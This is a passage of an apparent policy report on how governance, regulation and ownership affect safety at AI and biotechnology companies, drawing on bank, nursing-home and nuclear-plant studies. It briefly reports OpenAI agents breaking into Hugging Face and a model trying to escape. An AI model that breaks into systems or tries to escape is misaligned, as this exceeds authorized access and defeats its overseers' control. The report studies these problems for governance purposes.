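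A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaigners' assessment of the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board. The company had also dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, the last shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two months after the agreement, it signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. The campaigners are openly hostile to OpenAI, but they are right that an agreement about who appoints directors did little to prevent any of this.

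Attorney General Bonta's office has confirmed that it is still investigating the company, according to Bracy and Aguilar, and has announced that it is looking into the Hugging Face attack.

Nobody can use charity law in this way against Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, because their assets have always belonged to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a stated mission, but only its shareholders can enforce the duties that come with that status. The nearest substitute is consumer protection law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta, for $5 billion. The settlement also required the company to create an independent privacy committee of directors, whom Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. A regulator can therefore change the board of a founder-controlled company, but only if it has evidence that the company broke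 the law. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents.

### What staff have achieved

Employees can pressure a company without legal standing, because it loses their work if they leave. In 2018, Google's staff got the company to withdraw from Project Maven. Their pressure also led Google to publish AI principles that June, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

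Neither gain fully lasted. Palantir, a defence software company, took over much of the work on Maven, so the Pentagon still got its system. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The promise had lasted less than seven years, and employees had no formal way to stop its removal.

One person can sometimes be enough to change a company's policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and released former employees from the ones they had signed.

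In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to report dangers to boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection against retaliation. California later required some of these measures by law.

OpenAI's managers could grant Kokotajlo's demand in a day and give up almost nothing, and refusing would have looked terrible. A demand to shelve a model worth $20 billion is much harder to grant, and granting it would also lower the value of the staff's own shares. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used the same power to defeat a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive. Staff pressure therefore helps safety only when enough hard-to-replace employees want it to, and they will become easier to replace as AI systems do more of the research.

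### What legislators now require

Legislators can impose requirements on a company regardless of who owns it. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| | Date | Internal governance | Outside audit | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
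| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers governance, and follow it | Not required, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors | Protection for staff who manage serious safety risks, and an anonymous channel |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | Not required | No special protection, though New York's general law applies |
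| EU code | Published July 2025; the EU can impose fines from 2 August 2026 | Assign oversight, management and checking of risks to specific people or bodies | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder to staff of the policy |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them and an independent board committee | An external auditor or evaluator | Not among its four commitments |

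The strictest parts of SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must explain in its framework how its internal governance will ensure that it follows the framework. Developers can choose their own governance arrangements, so a company could comply by disclosing that its chief executive makes every decision alone.

SB 53 requires large developers to keep an anonymous channel open for whistleblowers, update each whistleblower monthly on what they are doing about the report, and brief their directors on reports every quarter. The law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem by chance may not be protected.

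California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is 0.005% of the $20 billion at stake in the earlier example, so the law probably works mostly through embarrassment and the risk of further lawsuits. New York's penalties are similar for a first violation but rise to as much as $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315. Congress could override these state laws.

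The EU code comes closest to prescribing a governance structure. A company that signs it must decide which body, such as a board committee, oversees the risk of large-scale harm, which managers are responsible for it, and who checks their work. This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every developer of the most capable models sold there, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

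After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and controls for shutting models down. A company may support such a law for selfish reasons, since it would bind competitors too, but such laws are among the few ways to reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution for all of them.

### The White House accord

The AI Responsibility Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to stop the models from accessing computer systems without authorization. Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee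 receives the reports. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

Donald Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the force's members met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines.

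Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow review of them and then report favourably. Two companies could both keep the promise while one got a far more rigorous audit than the other. The criticism is sound, although Avani Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would profit from stricter standards.

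The board committee has a similar weakness at a company with a controlling founder. Musk's shares let him elect most of SpaceX's directors, and boards normally choose their own committees. Every committee member could be formally independent of SpaceX's managers and still owe their seat to Musk.

Even so, the accord may matter most at Meta and xAI, which have accepted few other outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees and had promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. If Meta hires a competent auditor who reports to directors, that will be a real change in its governance, though Meta could legally dismiss the auditor the following year.

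### What remains after a founder-controlled listing

If founders keep voting control when their company lists, other shareholders cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. Listing does give those shareholders new legal leverage, because federal law forbids listed companies to mislead investors about important facts. A false claim about safety in a prospectus or annual report can therefore lead to a lawsuit or an SEC investigation. This encourages companies to make accurate statements, and possibly vaguer ones, but it does not stop them from taking a large risk that they openly disclose. At SpaceX, a bylaw also sends shareholders' claims to arbitration.

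The main ways to move an unwilling founder are legislation, enforcement of existing law and pressure from staff. Legislation is the most dependable because it doesn't need the founder's agreement and stays in force if attitudes inside the company change. So far, however, American legislators have mostly required companies to describe their governance, and have not decided who elects the board or who may stop a release.

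Outsiders can also persuade founders, and the seven at Anthropic may be easier to persuade than most. But an outsider who relies on persuasion has no remedy if the founders change their minds.

The evidence for premise 4 is strongest when a company needs something outsiders can withhold. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, just as young companies need their first investors. OpenAI will be in that position again when it lists its shares. Bracy and Aguilar have asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until the company discloses what its unusual governance could cost investors, though they note that the agency has been moving towards requiring less disclosure from large new listings. California's attorney general has more reason than the SEC to listen, and he and OpenAI can amend their agreement in writing. Campaigners who want separate boards will have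 more leverage before the offering than after it.

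## Governance at biotechnology companies

At biotechnology companies, the decisions that affect pandemic risk are mostly small ones made by people well below the board. An order reviewer at a DNA synthesis company decides whether to fill an order. A scientist and a biosafety officer decide how to run an experiment on a virus and what level of containment to use. A research team decides which genomes to train a model on and whether to let anyone download it. A reform that changes only who elects the directors could leave all these decisions unchanged.

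### How DNA makers screen orders

To screen an order, the company compares the DNA sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. They did so because the government had not yet written any guidance for DNA makers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, so many small companies could make up the rest.

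In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA and screens its orders, calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system". The members have agreed on how a responsible company should behave but must trust one another to do it. He also warns that databases of known threats work less well as AI helps scientists design sequences unlike anything in nature, so the tools need to improve as well as the rules.

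### Why screening costs the careful company

Suppose it costs $80 to make an order that sells for $100, and screening adds an average of $5. A company earns $15 on the order if it screens and $20 if it doesn't. A company that doesn't screen can cut its price to $94 and still earn $14, while a competitor that screens would earn only $9 at that price. Honest customers have little reason to pay extra for screening, because they know their own orders are harmless.

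The careful company also delays some orders and turns others away, while a careless one loses nothing unless somebody traces an outbreak to it. This is the externality from the argument for reform, but most of these companies would like a law to remove it. Gammack writes that companies don't usually ask the government to regulate them, but DNA makers do. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would give careful companies an advantage, since the others would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

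### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and turned it into a condition of federal research funding in 2024. An executive order of May 2025 withdrew the 2024 version, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The government issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

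| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy on screening (NSTM-6) | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and through them their suppliers | Issued in November 2026, with full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Gene synthesis providers, whoever the buyer is | Introduced in January 2026, not yet law |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Sellers of certain high-risk products and of benchtop machines that make DNA | Still a proposal in October 2026 |
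| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new American policy, under which anyone who takes federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also test suppliers with mock orders. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that an approved tool has not authorised, with a limited exception for offline use.

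This is a large change from the previous framework, under which suppliers attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement in which the company "self-attests" that it complies.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so its effect on a supplier depends on who its customers are. If the supplier in the example above must either screen everything or give up its federally funded customers, and those customers account for a fraction *φ* of its orders, giving them up leaves it with (1 − *φ*) × $20 per original order, compared with $15 if it screens. It earns more without screening when *φ* is below a quarter. The policy therefore gives companies that sell mainly to private buyers the least reason to screen.

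Closing this gap would require an act of Congress. S. 3741, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so a member would have to reintroduce the legislation. In June 2026, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces. California legislators have proposed a similar rule for their state.

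The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The biosecurity part would impose screening and reporting duties, and an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, as OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports.

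Nucleic acid suppliers in countries that don't require screening may still adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States makes screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers will screen to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but not for companies that sell only in their home country.

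### What a DNA maker's board could change

Directors decide whether the company seeks certification, how much it spends on screening, and whether the sales department can overrule the person who wants to refuse an order, though they will rarely consider individual orders themselves.

The last of these is the easiest to fix. A board could give the head of biosecurity the final say on orders, allow only the directors to overrule a refusal, and have one director meet with that person without the chief executive present. A company with five directors doesn't need a separate biosecurity committee for this, but a large company might, particularly if its DNA business is a subsidiary. Danaher's directors, for example, oversee many businesses besides Integrated DNA Technologies and could easily go years without discussing a suspicious order.

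A charter clause would work better at a biotechnology company than at an AI company, because it would not have to list technical safeguards. A rule such as "the company will not ship DNA that it has not screened to the strictest standard in any country where it sells" would stay usable as screening tools improved, and an auditor could check it.

Venture investors could make screening a condition of early funding, as the US government now does for grants. Insurers could refuse liability cover to companies without an approved screening tool, and the threat of losing cover for ordinary accidents might be enough to persuade companies to adopt one.

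There is little published evidence on whether any of this would help. NTI and Gammack name no company that has made biosecurity a formal duty of its directors, though both are writing about legislation and had no particular reason to look for one. Twist Bioscience employs a head of biosecurity, James Diggans, who has also chaired the industry consortium, but his is a staff job and doesn't guarantee that the directors hear from him. Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers organisms for other companies, gives ten-vote shares to its founders and employees. Staff could in principle use those votes to defend a safety rule, but the company created the shares to protect its long-term plans, not to prevent misuse. Twist and Ginkgo are publicly listed and must describe their board committees to shareholders every year, while most DNA makers are private and have no such obligation.

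At other companies, the public statements come from lower in the organization. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a notice to customers about the 2024 framework, is signed by the quality assurance department. This may be adequate for a routine matter, but it means a later manager could cut the screening budget without breaking a promise by any director.

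The new policy could still get directors involved. It ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The Act also covers anyone who causes someone else to make a false claim, so a supplier that lied about its screening could owe large damages. Shareholders who sue directors for poor monitoring usually have to show that the company broke the law and lost money, and a case like this would give them evidence of both.

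Publishing which suppliers screen badly would put pressure on them, but it would also help anyone looking for a careless one. Outsiders who want to check on AI boards hardly face this problem. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It therefore also aims to avoid disclosures that would identify the weak providers. Results like these could go to NIST and to each company's own directors, but shareholders and journalists, who have supplied much of the pressure on AI companies, would not see them.

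### Private laboratories

Most American biosafety rules are conditions of federal funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has guidelines for work with recombinant and synthetic DNA. An institution that receives NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all such work, including projects funded by others. A company that receives no NIH money can choose whether to follow them.

The government repeated this pattern in July 2026 with a policy on gain-of-function research, which covers experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, as writing that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise" must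 monitor risks. But the policy currently affects only federally supported research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it leaves privately funded work to a group of officials who will "explore" further action.

For the research it covers, the policy changes who can stop a project. Institutions must name an official responsible for that research and set up a body to review it. If a project that has passed federal review later looks like it may fall under the ban, work must stop immediately and the government must be notified within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The engineer at an AI company who saw a model try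 to escape had no comparable rule to cite.

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objects that the banned categories are too broad and that stopping such work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see money go into safer facilities and training. If the objection is right, extending the policy to private companies, some of which make vaccines, would make responding to outbreaks harder still.

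Under the select agent rules, anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, regardless of who funds the work. Inspectors visit, and the FBI vets the people with access. Each registered organisation must also name a "responsible official" with the authority to act on its behalf. This legally required role is close to the named director that a reformer might ask for. However, the rules cover only listed pathogens and toxins, so they may not cover a new or modified pathogen.

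Institutional biosafety committees handle day-to-day oversight under the NIH guidelines. Each has at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. The committee reviews the planned experiment, the containment and the staff's training. Many of the riskier experiments cannot begin until the committee approves them.

A biosafety committee is a stronger check than the OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release, because an experiment cannot go ahead until the committee approves it. But the institution appoints the committee's members, and a company that set up its committee voluntarily can dissolve it after an unwelcome decision. The committees also concentrate on laboratory accidents and may have little to say about how others could misuse the results.

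In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the federal guidelines for DNA research to everyone in the city, including private companies, regardless of federal funding. Harvard's plans for a new DNA laboratory had alarmed the mayor and many residents in 1976, and the city had paused the riskier experiments and asked a panel of ordinary citizens to study the question. Companies need a permit and a biosafety committee, and the city's health department oversees them.

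The rules evidently did not drive the industry out of Cambridge, which became one of the largest centres of biotechnology in the world. The universities explain most of that growth, so it doesn't prove that the rules helped, though companies may have liked knowing exactly what the city would allow.

Few places have such an ordinance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have been discovered only by accident. In Reedley, California, a city code officer found one in 2022 after noticing a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty building. Board reform does not help in cases like this, where the people in charge are hiding the laboratory.

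Governance reform could do more at an ordinary, well-intentioned private company that has no federal grants. The board could adopt the NIH guidelines in full, require its own consent before anyone dissolves the biosafety committee, and let the committee's outside members write directly to a director. A charter clause could make these measures harder to reverse. Investors could easily ask for them, since the company can copy the rules that universities already follow. It is hard to establish how many private companies have taken these steps, because those outside the federal system have no general duty to report them.

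### Biological design software

The developers of biological design software have mostly regulated themselves. In 2024, more than a hundred scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments, including one to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They signed as individuals, so the commitments still apply to them if they change jobs but do not bind their employers.

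Some developers have withheld data or models:

- **The Arc Institute** left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2. Its researchers and their partners described this as a safety measure when they released the model in 2025.
- **EvolutionaryScale**, a public benefit corporation whose team has since joined the nonprofit Biohub, removed data on viruses and dangerous toxins before training the open version of its protein model, ESM3.
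- **Microsoft** researchers led by Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, found a weakness in DNA screening tools. They told the toolmakers first, and published in 2025 only after most had installed a fix. An independent biosecurity organisation now decides who may see the sensitive data.
- **Google DeepMind** published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code and let academics have the model six months later. It explained the restriction partly by the commercial needs of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

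Published accounts of these decisions mostly credit researchers and executives, with little about any role directors played. As the AlphaFold case illustrates, withholding a model is not always a sign of caution, because profit can be a reason to keep a model closed as well as to release it.

Few laws cover this software. The July 2026 policy generally exempts purely computational research, although it does cover laboratory work that follows from it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by its units of training data and then by six. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

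6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

That is about 2% of California's threshold. A law that measures danger by computing power can therefore exclude a model that is among the most capable in biology.

A board's most useful step would be to require its approval before anyone outside can download a model. It could also list the kinds of data that researchers need permission to use, and have an outside biologist review each release. At a nonprofit like the Arc Institute, donors could make these measures a condition of their grants. Insurers have less influence, since a developer that gives its model away may need little insurance.

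### How the problem differs from AI

The decisions in the two industries differ enormously in value. In the earlier example, a $20 billion release was bad for society if its chance of causing $100 trillion of harm was above 1 in 5,000. A DNA maker that refuses a suspicious $1,000 order, at the same 20% margin as above, loses $200. Against the same harm, refusing is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is more than:

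$200 / $100 trillion = 1 in 500 billion

This leaves out the harm to honest customers whose orders the company refuses by mistake, but even a large allowance for that harm would not change the conclusion. Directors don't need protection from shareholders to give up $200. The main expense is screening every harmless order, and competition makes that hard for one company to do alone. A trust or a special class of shares might help an AI board turn down $20 billion, but it would do very little to solve this problem.

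The danger also usually comes from a customer rather than the company's own product. If one company refuses an order and another fills it, the public is no safer, so a single company's refusals can achieve almost nothing. The new American policy reduces this problem by having screening tools report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so that a refusal does some good even if the customer tries elsewhere.

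Biotechnology has more companies than AI, and most are smaller, which weakens the premise that a few companies' decisions carry most of the risk. A campaigner can learn who controls five AI developers in a week but would need far longer to do the same for every DNA maker, contract laboratory and software team. The companies willing to adopt a new charter clause would probably be the ones that already screen carefully. The number of companies is less of a problem for regulators, because one rule can bind every supplier. Regulators also have decades of practice in biotechnology. The NIH guidelines date from 1976, while the first American law aimed at frontier AI developers took effect in 2026.

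Board reform can add the most where the older regulation does not apply, mainly at privately funded laboratories and developers of biological design software. For companies that make synthetic DNA, a law covering every buyer would do more than reforming boards one at a time, and many of these companies are already asking for such a law.

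## What other industries show about governance and accidents

The evidence for premise 3, that governance changes what companies decide, has so far come from a few episodes at AI companies. Banks, nursing homes, nuclear plants and chemical plants offer much larger samples, and researchers can count their losses, deaths and fires.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks are a useful comparison for AI developers because, in both industries, taxpayers and the rest of the economy bear part of the loss when a risky bet fails badly.

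Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how much power each bank gave to the people managing its risks. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent member who had worked in finance and whether it met more often than average.

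Ellul and Yerramilli then looked at "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. If one bank's shares fell by an average of 10% on its worst days, the shares of a similar bank with stronger risk managers would have fallen by about 9%. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans. When they compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, a one standard deviation rise in the index went with a 13.2% fall in tail risk.

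The main weakness is that a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer wrongly gets credit for the lower risk. Comparing the same bank over time removes permanent differences in culture, but not a change of attitude that leads the bank to do both at once. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Another weakness is that share prices measure only the owners' losses.

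By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, and the industry still had its worst crisis since the 1930s. The banks differed much more in how senior the officer was. Even in 2009, fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid people. An AI company that creates the post and gives it to someone junior may gain very little.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer left around April 2022, just as interest rates were starting to rise, and the bank took almost a year to find a replacement, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Rising rates helped cause the bank's collapse in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed senior managers for failing to manage basic risks, directors for failing to hold them accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The vacancy may have been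 more a symptom of poor governance than a cause of the collapse, since a board that tolerates such a long gap is probably careless about other things too.

### Why boards that served shareholders did worse

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, compared the share returns of 164 large banks from July 2007 to December 2008. The banks came from more than 30 countries, and each had over $50 billion in assets. According to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz measured how "shareholder-friendly" each board was with an index of its independence, committees, size and transparency. Investors usually regard a high score as good governance.

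*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis and had not been less risky before it. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that either the conventional view of good governance is wrong or these boards took risks that the market was rewarding at the time. They think the returns in 2006 support the second explanation. The quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost 85% of their share value on average, after gaining 39% in 2006, while the best quarter lost 15% after gaining 26%.

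However, a poor share return is an imperfect sign of recklessness. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards also had worse returns, but had not taken more risk beforehand. These firms raised more new capital during the crisis, when share prices were low. That was expensive for existing shareholders, but it protected lenders and probably helped the firms survive. Some of the boards with the worst returns may therefore have done what the public would have wanted.

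The findings on ownership are harder to explain away. Erkens and colleagues found that firms in which institutional investors, such as pension funds, held more of the shares had taken more risk before the crisis. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability*, found that shareholder-friendly governance was associated with more risk at larger banks and in countries with generous government safety nets, where taxpayers would cover more of the losses. They also tested this using a change in governance rules that the banks had not chosen, which makes it less likely that the result arose because risk-loving banks chose shareholder-friendly governance.

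VoxEU's *Corporate governance banks and financial stability* attributes the greater risk-taking of banks with shareholder-friendly boards to limited liability, which caps owners' losses. The same cap gives AI companies a reason to take too much risk, so a board that serves its shareholders faithfully will take more risk. Stulz (2012), in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, says there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

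Stulz also found that American banks did worse when their chief executives owned more stock. James Cayne had about $1.1 billion in Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld had $911.5 million in Lehman Brothers, and both banks collapsed in 2008. Stulz concludes that such executives thought the risks were good for their shareholders and for themselves. Having their own money at stake did not make them careful enough, which is a reason to doubt that large stakes will restrain AI founders.

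Expertise did not guarantee caution either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk and had higher value before the financial crisis, but performed worse once it came. Experts who are looking for profit may be better at finding profitable risks. An AI researcher on a board could likewise use her knowledge to stop a dangerous model or to reassure the other directors that it is safe.

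Giving every share one vote at Alphabet and Meta, as campaigners want, would let outside shareholders overrule a reckless founder, but the bank studies give little reason to expect them to want more caution than he does. Outside shareholders' weak support for AI proposals is consistent with this. A safety reformer should prefer to move power to people with no financial stake, as Anthropic did with part of its board. The case for equal voting is stronger where a founder is unusually willing to take risks, because ordinary shareholders at least have other savings to protect.

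The comparison with banks is not exact, because AI developers do not have deposit insurance. But other people would bear even more of the loss from an AI catastrophe than from a bank failure.

### New owners at nursing homes and nuclear plants

A change of owner is a more direct test because researchers can compare the same building before and after. Two careful studies of this kind found opposite results.

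*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms buy companies to make them more profitable and usually sell them again. The study covers 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017, and 4.2 million patients whose short stays were paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. It measures deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

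In a simple comparison with other homes, mortality rises by about 2% after a private equity firm buys a home. But the homes took in healthier patients after a purchase, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues used distance to correct for this, since patients tend to choose a home nearby. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill someone is, so patients who go there because of distance make a fairer comparison. With this method, mortality rises by 11%, or roughly one or two more deaths per hundred patients. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the rise at 10% and estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

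Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase, and the homes' official quality ratings fell. Interest payments more than tripled. The main weakness is that private equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes they passed over. The effect also varies, and some patients benefited slightly. Other researchers found that private equity homes coped with COVID-19 as well as other homes or better.

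Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied a similar change with a much better outcome. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Many people feared the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others.

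*Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), which contains an earlier version of the study, estimates that selling the reactors reduced unplanned power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' average radiation exposure fell by 18%. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but the data rule out even a moderate increase in them. The reactors also produced more electricity after they were sold. They were not chosen for sale at random, though sold and unsold reactors had similar safety records beforehand.

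Profit-seeking owners made one industry more dangerous and the other apparently safer. The likeliest explanation is who paid for a mistake. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour. A fault that shuts it for 30 days costs the owner:

1,000 × 24 × 30 × $30 = $21.6 million

A stronger profit motive makes an owner respond more to whatever incentives already exist. A utility with regulated prices could pass some costs on to its customers, while an owner selling at market prices could not. At a nursing home, the government provides about 75% of the revenue and patients tend to choose the closest home whatever its quality, so worse care costs the owner little.

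A regulator supplied much of the incentive for safety at the reactors. Hausman warns that her result depends on an agency that can shut unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close. She could not measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, and she expects owners to do too little to reduce it because their liability is limited.

A frontier developer also loses revenue while a model is offline, so it has a reason to prevent faults that would take it offline. But American regulators have no general power to order a model withdrawn, so the developer mostly decides for itself whether a fault is serious enough to withdraw the model.

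### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled some of Denmark's largest companies for generations, among them the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder permanently gives the controlling shares to a foundation. The foundation's board does not answer to any owners, so these companies are the closest precedent for OpenAI's structure and for Anthropic's trust.

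Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In 2004, he and Caspar Rose found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with three colleagues, found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owner.

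Low borrowing is a sign of caution. These results also answer the objection that a company without profit-seeking owners must fall behind. But founders usually hand over a company that is already successful, and founders who give away a fortune may have built unusual companies. The studies also measure finances and survival, not accidents. Danish foundations often exist partly to help the company prosper, so their directors rarely have to choose between the business and the mission.

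Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann also compared about a hundred of these companies with each other. The companies were more profitable when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the company, for instance because fewer people sat on both boards. This is probably because directors judge managers more objectively when they are not judging their own decisions, and that reason applies to safety as well. The finding supports the critics who want more separation between OpenAI's two boards.

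Danish foundations also have safeguards against mission drift that Anthropic's trust lacks. A state authority supervises them, and a foundation generally needs official permission to change its purpose. At the Carlsberg Foundation, which dates from 1876, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the directors from among the academy's members, so directors do not choose their own successors. An AI company's trust could have a scientific academy elect its trustees in the same way.

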